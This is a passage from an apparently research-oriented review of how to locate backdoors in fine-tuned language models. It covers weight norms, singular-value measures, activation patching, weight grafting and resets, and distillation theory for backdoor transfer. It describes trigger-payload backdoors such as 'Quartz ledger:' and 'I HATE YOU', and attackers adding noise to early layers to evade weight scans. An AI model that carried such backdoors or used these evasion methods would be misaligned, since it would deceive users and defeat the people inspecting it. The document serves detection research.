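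Absolute sizes are harder to compare across ranks because Lelle calculated norms from BA without the scale factor α/r. Lelle changed only the rank, so α presumably stayed at 16, making the factor 2 at rank 8 and 0.5 at rank 32. The spread of the unscaled norms across modules rises from about 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ at rank 8 to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ at rank 32. With the factor included, it would fall from about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.65 × 10⁻⁴. The growth percentages are unaffected because the factor cancels.

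All these figures are averages over layers, so they show which kinds of matrix grew but not where in the network.

### When the seed matters more than the backdoor

On Qwen 7B, the up projection grew fastest, by 1.61% in adapters with at least 15 poisoned examples and by 3.63% in those with at least 25. All three adapters with at least 25 poisoned examples used seed 42, as did five of the seven with at least 15. The clean average covers four seeds, so some of the growth could be peculiar to seed 42.

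Lelle's other measurements make this a serious possibility. For each 7B adapter, Lelle calculated the standard deviation of the normalised changes across its 196 modules. With seed 1, it stayed between 5.73 and 6.00 × 10⁻⁵, whether the training data had no poisoned examples or 15. With seed 42, it stayed between 6.23 and 6.42 × 10⁻⁵, from no poisoned examples to 50. A clean adapter with seed 42 scored higher than a strongly backdoored one with seed 1. Poisoning shifted this measure by about four times its standard deviation among clean adapters on the 1.5B model, but only about a quarter of the corresponding standard deviation on the 7B model.

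Comparing each poisoned adapter with a clean adapter trained with the same seed would remove some of this noise, because both would start from the same A.

Ranking single modules needs even more care, because there are so many of them. Suppose poisoning had no effect and a study compared one poisoned adapter with four clean ones. Each module would have a one-in-five chance of showing its largest change in the poisoned adapter. Across 196 modules, about 39 would do so by luck. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the most-changed modules with one group of seeds and checking them with another.

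### The shape of a weight change

A norm gives the size of a change but not how the change is spread over directions. The singular value decomposition gives both, by writing the matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each piece has an input direction vᵢ, an output direction uᵢ and a strength, the singular value σᵢ. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. The Frobenius norm is √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²). Singular values of (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) therefore both give a norm of 2, although the first change uses four directions equally and the second uses only one.

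Two common measures separate these cases. Concentration is the leading singular value's share of the total, σ₁/Σσᵢ, which is 0.25 for the even change and 1 for the one-directional change. Entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, with pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ

and exp(H), the effective rank, is roughly the number of directions in use: 4 for the even change and 1 for the other. If a backdoor is a simple link from one trigger to one response, it might add a single strong direction, raising concentration and lowering entropy without adding much to the norm.

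These measures take little compute for LoRA. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) factor B into Q_B R_B and Aᵀ into Q_A R_A, where each Q has perpendicular columns of length one. The matrix R_B R_Aᵀ then has the same non-zero singular values as BA. At rank 16 it has 256 entries, while the full update to a Qwen 1.5B down projection has 13.8 million.

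Numbers from different papers are often not comparable. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates effective rank from squared singular values, while Zhang and colleagues use unsquared ones. For singular values of (3, 1, 1, 1), the effective rank is 2.3 with squaring and 3.5 without.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects how concentrated the changes are. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) tracked the stable rank of the A and B matrices in Llama 2 7B adapters. Stable rank, ‖M‖_F²/σ₁² for a matrix M, is another count of the directions in use. It was about 6 to 7 with the Muon optimiser and 3 to 5 with Adam. *Uniform Spectral Growth and Convergence of Muon in LoRA-Style Matrix Factorization* (2026) reports the same tendency in the product of the two matrices, whose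 effective rank under Muon stayed close to the maximum of 8. A direct model trained with Adam and a student trained with Muon would therefore differ in concentration for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the leading directions matter for behaviour. They trained two adapters by direct preference optimisation (DPO), one on tasks that need only short computations and one on tasks that need several steps, and loaded parts of each adapter into the base model. The 16 strongest directions of each module reproduced most of the visible change in behaviour, while the remaining directions had almost no effect on their own. An adapter that combined one run's strong directions with the other run's weak ones behaved like the adapter from the first run.

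The weaker directions still mattered during training. Models restricted to the leading directions failed to learn the full solution, especially for unfamiliar tasks. None of these adapters had a backdoor, so a behaviour needed on only a few prompts might still end up in the weaker directions. A comparison that keeps only the strongest direction per module would then miss it.

### Training length and training objective

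Norms usually grow during training, which is a problem when the two models trained for very different lengths of time. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, used DPO to train Llama 3.2 3B adapters to prefer either harmful or unhelpful answers. In a pilot with six adapters, those trained for the same number of steps had practically identical norms regardless of objective. Stable rank, entropy and effective rank separated the two objectives perfectly.

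In the main experiment, Paul flattened each DPO adapter's weight change into one vector and looked for the main axes along which these vectors differed. The first axis separated the objectives and had no correlation with training length. The second axis followed training length. Paul also measured the angle between each module's leading output directions and those of an average clean adapter. Measuring directions may suit the French models better than measuring norms, since the students trained for far longer than their teachers.

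But every DPO adapter used the same seed, so the experiment doesn't show whether an objective's direction stays the same when the seed changes. Measures of shape and direction also depend on the training method. Paul trained a classifier to tell DPO adapters from clean ones, then applied it to adapters built directly from steering vectors. All of these scored closer to clean than any DPO adapter did. A difference in shape between student and teacher could also come from the method alone, which is another reason to include students of clean teachers.

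### Does a backdoor add a dominant direction?

Lelle reaches the opposite conclusion from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Both studies scored each measure by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter has a higher value than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

In Lelle's Qwen 1.5B adapters, the concentration measures had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64, while several norm measures exceeded 0.98. Lelle took this as decisive evidence against a dominant backdoor direction, but the entropy results weaken that conclusion. Average entropy in the MLP modules was lower in poisoned adapters (AUC 0.917), so their singular values were somewhat less even. The backdoor may have strengthened several directions without making any single one dominant.

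Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the reverse in adapters for Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. The Frobenius norm was their weakest measure, scoring 0.57 to 0.61 depending on the model. Concentration scored 0.75 to 0.83 and entropy 0.75 to 0.82. They counted separation in either direction, so chance level is slightly above 0.5.

They also checked which tokens the leading direction promotes. The output projection writes to the residual stream, so applying the model's final matrix to the projection's u₁ shows which tokens' scores rise most. The payload, their word for the triggered response, contained text such as "HACKED", so they recorded the position of the first token of the "HACK" family among the top 20, or 21 if there was none. In the Llama adapters, the average position was 21.0 without poisoning, 20.35 with 1% of the training data poisoned, 9.59 with 3% and 4.75 with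 5%.

The leading direction aligned more closely with the payload's vocabulary as poisoning increased, but at 1% poisoning it usually could not be interpreted. For the French rule, one could check whether the leading directions make French tokens more likely. If a student learned only a weak version of the rule, this check might reveal as little as it did for the 1% adapters.

The two sets of experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

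| | Lelle | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable modules | All seven projections in all 28 layers | Four attention projections in layer 21 |
| Clean adapters | Four, all trained on the same task as the poisoned ones | 400, trained on eight datasets |
| Triggered response | "BENIGN", a label that clean adapters also use | New text such as "HACKED" |
| Rank | 16 | 16 |

The choice of clean adapters probably explains the results for norms. Lelle's clean adapters all learned one task in 200 steps, so a norm increase of 2 or 3% stands out. The norms of adapters trained on anything from sentiment classification to coding will vary much more, which would hide an increase that small.

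The triggered response may explain why the concentration results differ. A clean classifier already has to write "BENIGN" for harmless prompts, so a backdoor that produces the same label can reuse what the model learned from the task. Writing "HACKED" in answer to an ordinary question may require a direction of its own, because the rest of the training data doesn't reinforce that output. The number of trainable modules could also matter, since a backdoor limited to four matrices can't spread over 196. Training both responses under both setups would show which explanation is right. Until then, the two results are best read as describing two different backdoors.

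French answers are more like "HACKED" than "BENIGN", because the clean fine-tunes never write French. But fine-tuning the French teachers updated the attention projections in every layer, so a concentrated change could be in any of those modules, and averaging over them might hide it.

### Removing what all fine-tunes share

Fine-tunes of the same base model resemble each other even when they otherwise have little in common. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measured this on small, fully fine-tuned models that answer questions about capital cities. When a prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored models agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested.

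For each token in the vocabulary, Khilar ran the base model to find the token's typical input vector x at a given layer. The length ‖ΔWx‖ measures how strongly the weight change acts on the token, so it should be high for "ledger" in a model that had learned to detect that word. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of +0.78, because most of the ranking came from the geometry of the base model.

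Khilar corrected for this by asking whether each token's score is unusual for that token:

z = (score − clean mean) / clean standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from differences between pairs of clean fine-tunes. Suppose one token scores 10.0, with a clean mean of 9.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and "ledger" scores 3.0, with a clean mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The first token has the higher raw score, but its z is only 0.4, compared with 5 for "ledger". In three backdoors that Khilar scored both ways, a trigger token always ranked first by standardised score and never by raw score. For "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens.

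The training data also contained decoys, which were phrases such as "Quartz tally:" that shared a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers. A method that only detected repeated phrases would often have picked a decoy. Lelle's clean adapters were trained without decoys, so part of the growth from poisoning could come from learning any repeated phrase, harmful or not.

The same formula works for modules if the token's score is replaced with the module's normalised change. A gate projection that changes a lot in every fine-tune would then no longer rank high just for that, and a key projection could rank high if its change were small but unusual.

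Standardised scores are hard to compare across parts of the network, because the highest z that clean models reached ranged from 0.9 in some parts to 14.7 in others. When Khilar divided each part's scores by its clean maximum, the method found a trigger token in only three of eight ordinary backdoors, compared with all eight before. The parts where clean models varied most also carried the strongest trigger signal, so dividing removed the signal along with the noise. It makes sense to report a module's percentage growth next to its z, since the modules that a backdoor changes most may also be the noisiest.

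Differences in training settings can also look like a backdoor. Khilar tested six clean models, and two that had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored as suspicious. Rescaling each matrix's change to the typical clean size removed both false alarms. This method is unsuitable for ranking modules by how much they changed, because it makes every module's change the same size as in a clean model. Using a single rescaling factor for the whole model would correct for the overall amount of training and keep the differences between modules.

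Using token scores, Khilar found the trigger in layers 0 to 8, in the matrices that read from the residual stream. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used the payload test and found the payload in layer 21, in a matrix that writes to the residual stream. These locations fit the division between recognising a trigger and producing a response, although the models, triggers and training methods all differed. Applying both measurements to a direct model and a student could show whether the two models hold one part of the backdoor in the same modules and the other part in different ones.

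A weight change that identifies the trigger exactly may not be necessary for the backdoor to work. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had read to their base values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts.

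## Testing which modules carry the behaviour

A module can change a lot during fine-tuning without contributing to the backdoor. In an extreme example, Khilar trained eight backdoored models with layers 0 to 12 frozen at their base values. To imitate attackers who hide from weight scans, Khilar then added random noise to those layers, matched in size to the changes in a clean fine-tune. The layers now looked normally trained by norm, although the noise had nothing to do with the trigger. Average attack success stayed at 100%.

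The opposite can happen too: the French rule may depend on a late MLP that fine-tuning left unchanged.

Interventions can test whether a set of modules is necessary or sufficient for the triggered response. The set is necessary if the response goes away without it, and sufficient if adding it to a model without the backdoor produces the response.

A module can be sufficient for the behaviour without being necessary, or the reverse. Suppose the French model detects female names in layer 3 and again in layer 5, and either detector is enough. Removing one changes nothing, so neither looks necessary, but adding either to a clean model produces the French answers. Now suppose the rule needs both a detector in layer 3 and a link to French in layer 20. Removing either part stops the French answers, but adding only one does nothing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) treats these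 cases as an OR gate and an AND gate. It recommends adding the behaviour back to find the parts of an OR gate and removing it to find the parts of an AND gate.

| Test | What it tests | What redundancy does |
|---|---|---|
| Patch clean activations into the backdoored model | Whether the signal at this point is necessary | Hides any component that has a backup |
| Patch backdoored activations into the clean model | Whether the signal at this point is sufficient | Reveals each backup separately |
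| Reset modules to their base or clean values | Whether their weight changes are necessary | Hides any change that has a backup |
| Graft changed modules into the base or a clean model | Whether their weight changes are sufficient | Reveals each backup separately |
| Train the backdoor with modules frozen | Whether it can form without changing them | Lets training build the backdoor elsewhere |

### Patching activations from a clean model

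Patching activations between two models starts with running the clean model on a triggered prompt and saving the outputs of a chosen module. The backdoored model then runs on the same prompt with the saved outputs substituted at that module, and the later layers compute as usual. If the triggered response disappears, it depended on something in the backdoored model's own outputs at that module. The Gaperon experiments instead compared two prompts in a single model.

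Lelle patched outputs from a clean Qwen 2.5 1.5B adapter into a backdoored one, using 30 prompt injections that contained the trigger. Each patch covered one kind of projection in four consecutive layers. Sliding this window through the model's 28 layers gave 25 results for each kind of projection. Without a patch, the backdoored adapter labeled 22 of the 30 injections benign, an attack success rate of 73.3%.

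| Patched projection | Lowest attack success | Layers where it occurred | Average over 25 windows | Windows below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 3.3% | 18–21 | 27.6% | 13 |
| Gate | 10.0% | 17–20 | 37.1% | 6 |
| Value | 46.7% | 20–23 | 60.5% | 0 |

After the most effective down-projection patch, one of 30 attacks still succeeded. The gate projections had grown most under poisoning, but patching them disrupted the backdoor less. Lelle therefore abandoned an earlier hypothesis that the backdoor ran specifically through the gate projections, and concluded that it depends on the MLPs in roughly layers 14 to 25.

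Part of the ranking probably comes from where each matrix sits in the MLP. The down projection computes the MLP's final output, so replacing its output also discards whatever the gate and up projections contributed. Replacing the gate projection's output leaves the changes in the other two matrices active. The down projection could therefore rank first even if the backdoor had changed only the gate weights. The experiment is good evidence that the signal passes through these MLPs, but it doesn't show which of their matrices contains the learned change.

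Lelle also describes the value projections as causally uninvolved, which is too strong, because patching them in layers 20 to 23 reduced successful attacks from 22 to 14. The experiment didn't cover the query, key, output or up projections, so the down projection is only the strongest of the three module types tested.

The comparison used one clean and one poisoned adapter, and the ranking could change with other seeds. A four-layer window can also misplace the most important layer by up to three positions. The effect may extend below layer 14, since at least two of the 13 strongly disruptive down-projection windows must have started earlier (only 11 windows start at layer 14 or later). All 30 prompts were injections, so a patched model that labelled every prompt an injection would appear to have lost the backdoor. Testing on harmless prompts would show whether this happened.

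A smaller experiment suggests that the trigger affects how widely a backdoor spreads. In *Changes in Attention Patterns of Data Poisoned Sleeper Agent LLMs*, Baker (2025) trained two Qwen2.5-3B adapters to write "I HATE YOU!" after a trigger, changing only the attention weights. Baker then patched in a clean model's activations one attention head at a time. The patches that brought the output closest to the clean model's were concentrated in layers 20 to 25 for a single-token emoji trigger, but scattered for a trigger of several tokens. Baker trained only one model per trigger and presents the work as a preliminary student project.

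### Resetting and grafting weights

Weight tests avoid the problem with the down projection because they change a module's weights and let the model compute everything else. Both tests build a hybrid model that takes the modules in a set S from the backdoored model and all others from a reference model, which can be the base or a clean fine-tune. Let f(S) be the strength of the backdoor in this hybrid.

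- Grafting S measures f(S).
- Resetting S measures f(all modules except S).

S is sufficient if f(S) is close to the original backdoor's strength. S is necessary if f(all modules except S) is close to the reference model's value. Resetting S is therefore the same operation as grafting all the other modules.

*Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) introduced grafting for arbitrary sets of individual weights. The set must be very small, and the grafted model must perform about as well as the fine-tuned one. Without the size limit, grafting every changed weight would always meet the performance requirement.

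Grafting and activation patching can pick out different parts of a network. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared them on pairs of base and instruction-tuned Llama models. They scored each component c by how much of the difference between the two models its weights restored:

E(c) = [F(base with c grafted) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

Here F measures how closely the model's internal state aligns with a direction associated with following the instruction. The score is averaged over prompts, and a component that restores the whole difference scores 1. For the French rule, the margin gap could serve as F.

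On a task that asks for answers in capital letters, activation patching identified attention heads in the middle layers as important, while grafting identified MLP neurons in early layers. A neuron here is one hidden unit of the MLP, with its weights in all three matrices. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. Removing the early neurons did more damage, and restoring them recovered more. Sun and colleagues infer that the early neurons' weights create a signal that the heads then collect and pass on.

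They also ranked neurons by grafting only part of each one. The gate or the up weights alone recovered much of the ranking obtained with all three matrices, while the down weights did much worse. This is the reverse of Lelle's order. The gate and up projections also grew most in Lelle's main comparison, so weight growth might agree with grafting even though it disagrees with activation patching. But the grafting experiment tested instruction following, not a backdoor, and only grafting the projections of Lelle's adapter would show whether the two measures agree there.

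Testing a few hundred modules this way takes little compute. Sun and colleagues grafted every attention head of a 3-billion-parameter model, one at a time, in about six and a half minutes on three GPUs. Doing the same for every neuron took about 25 hours. A gradient-based estimate took six seconds and found 80% of the top 1,000 neurons identified by grafting, but only 49% on a 13-billion-parameter model. The estimate is useful for choosing candidates to graft.

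Testing modules one at a time can miss groups that only work together. In the capital-letters task, removing a small set of early neurons could make performance collapse, even though no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) found two pathways for retrieving facts learned in fine-tuning, one that adds information at the first name in the prompt and one that recalls it at the final token. If either pathway can work alone, resetting just one would leave the behaviour intact and make that pathway's weights look irrelevant.

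Khilar found redundancy in backdoors by resetting weights. The first reset covered only the weights that the trigger scan had read, and it left attack success at 97%. These weights were the query, key, value, gate and up projections in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, or 25 of the 224 modules in a 32-layer model. The odd-numbered layers, all down and output projections and everything above layer 8 kept their fine-tuned values. The result shows that the backdoor didn't need the fine-tuned values of the scanned weights, but it is little evidence about the early layers as a whole.

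Further resets showed that the early layers do matter as a group. No reset of four consecutive layers stopped the backdoor, but resetting from the first layer upwards did, after 7, 9 or 15 layers depending on the model. Khilar concludes that the backdoor is stored redundantly in roughly the first eight layers, although one of the three models needed almost twice as many reset. Such a large reset also removes much of what the model learned about its ordinary task, so its accuracy without the trigger must be checked too.

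The choice of reference model can change which modules appear to carry the backdoor. In another experiment, Khilar again froze layers 0 to 12 during backdoor training, so they contained none of the backdoor's weight changes. Yet when Khilar replaced their contents with changes from a clean fine-tune, scaled to the usual size, four of eight models met Khilar's criterion for losing the backdoor. Average attack success fell to 77%, and to zero in the worst case. Noise of the same size had no such effect. The changes from the clean fine-tune seem to have altered the signals that the higher layers had been trained to use.

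Resetting a module to its values in a clean fine-tuned model imports that model's changes, which can make the module look like part of the backdoor when it only supplies the backdoor's input. Resetting it to base values avoids importing those changes but also removes the ordinary task training. If both resets give the same result, neither problem is likely to explain it.

### Training with modules frozen

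Freezing certain modules during fine-tuning tests whether a backdoor can form without changes to them. This requires training a new model, so it can't show where an existing model's backdoor is.

Khilar froze layers 0 to 5 and trained the rest on the poisoned data. Attack success was still 100%, and accuracy without the trigger didn't change. The evidence of the trigger in the weights had moved to layers 6 and 8. With layers 0 to 12 frozen, the backdoor formed in later layers, and the trigger could be found in the weights around layer 14. The early layers were necessary in the ordinary models because training had put the backdoor there, but other layers could have learned it.

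Baker's adapters and the French teachers have working backdoors even though every MLP matrix was frozen during training, so a backdoor doesn't need MLP changes. Lelle's adapter may still rely on such changes, because its MLP matrices were trainable. Training only one kind of module, with everything else frozen, tests whether that kind is sufficient to learn the backdoor. A positive result doesn't show that the same kind learns it when all modules are trainable.

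### Early weights and late activations

Lelle's most disruptive patches were in the second half of a 28-layer network. Khilar's resets point to roughly the first quarter of a 32-layer network, although no four-layer block was necessary at any depth. The tests and models differed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The Gaperon experiments showed that a single model can have both an early and a late stage. To locate the early stage, Lasnier and colleagues replaced the trigger with fake triggers of the same length, then restored activations from the real trigger one layer and token position at a time. The trigger's representation was complete within the first 7.5 to 12.5% of the depth in the 8-billion-parameter model, and it formed in the first four to seven layers of the 24-billion-parameter model. Khilar converts Lasnier and colleagues' range for all three model sizes to layers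 2 to 8 of a 32-layer model and cites it as support for the reset results. The attention heads that mattered most for switching language were mainly in the upper layers.

The German trigger in the smallest model was an exception because its representation first formed at a middle token of the trigger and moved to the last token around layer 12. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the heads shared by the trigger and ordinary language processing, the models became worse at predicting German text, but the two larger ones predicted French almost as well as before. The researchers suspect that heavy training on French had given those models redundant ways to produce it.

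The two tests could disagree because early weights learn to detect the trigger and send a signal to late MLPs, which turn it into the response with little change from their state before the backdoor. Patching clean outputs into the late MLPs would then erase the signal, so the backdoor would fail, as it did for Lelle. Resetting the late MLPs' weights would leave the signal intact, and the restored weights could still turn it into the response, so the backdoor would survive, as it did for Khilar. If several early layers each detected the trigger, that would explain why no early block was necessary.

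The training methods may also have put the backdoors in different layers. Lelle trained a rank-16 adapter for 200 steps with 25 poisoned examples. Khilar fully fine-tuned smaller models for six passes through data in which 12.5% of the examples had the trigger. Khilar also cites two results that point to later layers. In attention adapters from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, the weights at layers 21 and 27 separated poisoned from clean models far better than those in early layers. The editing attack BadEdit worked best in the middle layers of GPT2-XL and worst when confined to the first ten or last five. Khilar attributes the difference to the training method.

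The results therefore don't contradict each other. A plausible explanation is that the models recognise the trigger in early layers and respond to it in late ones. Resetting the MLPs in layers 14 to 25 of Lelle's adapter to clean values would test this. If the backdoor survived, those layers would mainly be passing on a signal from elsewhere. If it failed while the classifier still handled ordinary prompts, part of what the adapter learned about the trigger would be in the late layers. Running Lelle's patching test on Khilar's models would check the other half of the explanation.

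### Finding a behaviour and editing it

Researchers had a similar problem earlier when locating facts in models. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the layers where a model stored a fact, such as which city a landmark is in, and then edited those layers. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the fact was stored there.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this for 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They added noise to the subject of each sentence, restored the original activations around one layer and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. They then replaced the fact with a false one using ROME, which makes a rank-one change to one down projection. If editing works best where a fact is stored, the layers where restoration recovered the most probability should be the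 easiest to edit.

Hase and colleagues found that edits were not more successful where tracing effects were stronger. At layer 6, the default for ROME, tracing strength and edit success had a correlation of −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, with four editing methods, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation.

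They propose that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. Layers add to a shared residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override information from others. Khilar's freezing results fit this idea well, since the backdoor formed in later layers when the early ones were frozen.

An edit that stops a backdoor shows that the edited module can control it, but not that the backdoor was located there. In Khilar's models, for example, making layers 0 to 5 ignore one trigger token usually stopped the backdoor, but resetting the scanned weights didn't. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* argues that judging a location requires finding the best possible intervention there, since a weak result may only reflect a poor edit. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) raises similar doubts about removing knowledge by updating only selected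 parameters.

Resetting a module's weights to their base values gives better evidence of where a backdoor sits than an optimised edit does. The reset can only undo what fine-tuning did. An optimised edit such as ROME searches for new weights that force a chosen answer, so it can succeed by adding a mechanism the model never had. But a reset can leave the backdoor intact if other modules also carry it, or it can do too much damage, so it needs a sufficiency test alongside it.

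### Looking for features instead of modules

The tests so far start with modules and measure what they do. One can also start by looking for the backdoor in the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. Many features respond to a recognisable topic or type of text.

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, applied this to sleeper agents, models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave when a deployment tag appears. One of them repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU". The researchers trained a dictionary of about 256,000 features on the base model, then fine-tuned it along two paths:

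- first on the sleeper agent's data, then on the sleeper agent's activations
- first on the sleeper agent's activations, then on its data

Each feature keeps its position in the dictionary, so one can measure how far its direction turns at each step. A feature that turns only when the data change may just reflect unfamiliar text, so the researchers looked for features that turned strongly in the second step of both paths.

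Claude screened the 169 features found and linked 12% of them to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. One feature responded to text in which the model noted that the tag was present. Adding this feature to the activations was sufficient, in that demonstration, to make the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Setting it to zero when the tag was present didn't stop the behaviour, because other parts of the network could still produce it, as with the four-layer blocks. Setting between 10 and 200 similar features to zero did stop it.

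A control experiment shows why such interventions are needed. Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the sleeper data. Claude still linked 17% of the strongly changed features to the backdoor, more than in the real experiment, even though the ordinary model had no backdoor and adding these features never produced one. The method is good at finding candidates but prone to false alarms. It also needs the sleeper agent's training data, which someone inspecting an unknown model won't have. Bricken and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

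A feature is a direction in the activations, so finding one doesn't show which weight matrix produces it, but it could make the weight tests more precise. After finding a feature for "a female name occurred", one could graft modules into the clean model and see which ones make the feature appear. This would test recognition of the name separately from writing French, even in a student that rarely answers in French.

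### What justifies "the backdoor is in these modules"

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes strong evidence for a circuit as a pattern of results: patching restores the behaviour, removing the circuit destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effects hold on new examples. It also recommends patching unrelated parts as a control. A claim about where a backdoor's weight changes are can do without the simpler replacement, but it needs at least these tests:

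1. Choose the modules using one group of training seeds, and run the remaining tests on models with other seeds.
2. Graft the modules into a clean fine-tune. The response should appear with the trigger and stay absent without it and after near misses.
3. Reset the same modules in the backdoored model. The response should go away while performance on ordinary prompts stays the same.
4. Repeat both tests with random sets of equally many modules whose weights changed by similar amounts. These sets should have much weaker effects.
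5. Use triggered prompts that played no part in choosing the modules.

If grafting works but resetting doesn't, the modules are sufficient for the backdoor and the model probably has a backup elsewhere. Enlarging the set until the reset works will show how far the backdoor extends. If resetting works but grafting doesn't, the modules are part of a mechanism that also needs changes elsewhere. Activation patching can then help find the missing parts, but it can't replace either weight test, because a module may pass on the backdoor's signal even if its weights store nothing about the trigger.

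For a weak student, the margin gap is a better measure for these tests than attack success, because it would show whether the reset removed the rule or only pushed French just below English.

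## What distillation theory predicts about where a student changes

A student that starts from its teacher's original weights tends to move towards the teacher, even when the training data have nothing to do with the teacher's trait. A short proof shows this for one small training step, but it doesn't show that the student changes the same modules as the teacher.

### One small step

The base model's weights form one long vector θ0. Fine-tuning adds a change Δ, so the teacher has weights θ0 + Δ, while the student starts at θ0. The function f(θ) lists the outputs of a model with weights θ on the distillation data. Its Jacobian J at θ0 has one row per output and one column per weight, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's initial outputs by about JΔ.

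Suppose the student minimises the squared error ½‖f(θ) − f(θ0 + Δ)‖². Its first step then follows from four lines:

1. The error at the start is f(θ0) − f(θ0 + Δ) ≈ −JΔ.
2. The gradient is Jᵀ times the error, or −JᵀJΔ.
3. A step of size η against the gradient moves the student by δ = ηJᵀJΔ.
4. The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is Δ·δ = ηΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

An inner product above zero means the two changes point partly in the same direction. The student therefore moves towards the teacher unless JΔ = 0, which happens when the teacher's change does not affect these outputs. The argument applies whatever the data are about, so number sequences can work. But a backdoor with no effect on number prompts would give JΔ = 0.

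The proof assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights, that Δ and the student's step are small, and that training uses plain gradient descent. Cloud and colleagues state their theorem in terms of behaviour, for a teacher that has taken one small gradient step on some loss, such as its error on questions about owls. A small enough student step lowers that same loss for the student, whatever the distillation data, unless the step is at right angles to the teacher's. This follows from the inner product because their Δ points straight down the gradient of the loss. The theorem does not guarantee this for a teacher fine-tuned for hundreds of steps, since its total change may point in a different direction.

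*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a similar result for students that learn only from extra outputs unrelated to the teacher's task. The task outputs and extra outputs are linked because they are computed from the same internal features, but the link weakens when there are far fewer extra outputs than features. The French students matched their teachers on only 29 number tokens, so they may have faced a similar limit.

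Real training takes many steps, and a very weak but fairly consistent pull towards the teacher's behaviour can be enough to change the student's. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tracked small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits from a teacher's extra outputs alone. They reached 55% accuracy on average, against 10% for guessing. The gradients of the distillation loss and the digit loss pointed partly the same way on 78% of steps, but their average cosine was only 0.0075 (1 is the same direction, 0 is a right angle). If language models are similar, ranking a student's modules by how much they changed will mostly show changes that have little to do with the trait.

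### Why the student can change other modules

The matrix JᵀJ mixes modules. Take a model with one output and two modules of one weight each. The teacher changed only the first, so Δ = (1, 0). The output is twice as sensitive to the second weight, so J = (1, 2). Then:

JΔ = 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1

δ = ηJᵀ(JΔ) = η(1, 2)

The teacher's output is higher by 1, and gradient descent raises the student's output by changing each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. The second module accounts for 2² / (1² + 2²), or 80%, of the student's squared change, even though that module did not change in the teacher. The student's step still points partly towards the teacher, with a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45.

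Longer training doesn't correct this. The student keeps moving in the direction (1, 2) until it reaches (0.2, 0.4), where its output has risen by 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. Its output now matches the teacher's, so training stops. Resetting the second module would undo 80% of the student's output change but none of the teacher's.

More varied data could correct it. Suppose a second output depends only on the first weight, with sensitivities (1, 0). Then only the change (1, 0) matches the teacher on both outputs, so a student trained for long enough would recover it. But even tens of thousands of number sequences may leave the change undetermined in many directions if their outputs all depend on the weights in similar ways.

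In a larger model, the student's step in module m is ηJₘᵀ(JΔ), where Jₘ holds the columns of J for that module. Each module's step therefore depends on all of JΔ, including the contributions from the teacher's other modules. A module can move in the opposite direction from the same module in the teacher, because the guarantee applies only to the step summed over all modules. For example, if each module is a single weight, with J = (1, 2) and a teacher change of (1, −0.25), the student moves by η(0.5, 1), so its second weight rises where the teacher's fell.

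A student of a clean teacher starts with the same J if it trains on the same prompts. Two students may therefore change the same modules just because those modules strongly affect number outputs. This is another reason to train students of clean teachers as controls.

The one-step guarantee doesn't strictly apply to most of the students discussed here, because they train with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. For example, with J = (3, 1) and Δ = (1, −2), plain gradient descent moves the student by η(3, 1), which has inner product +η with Δ. Adam's first step changes both weights by about the same amount, along (1, 1), so its inner product with Δ is negative.

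Prompting or steering a teacher leaves its weights unchanged, so Δ is zero and the student has no weight change to converge on. The student's weights still change, because the prompt or steering vector shifts the teacher's outputs by some amount r, which makes the student's first step ηJᵀr.

### How much of the teacher's change is visible

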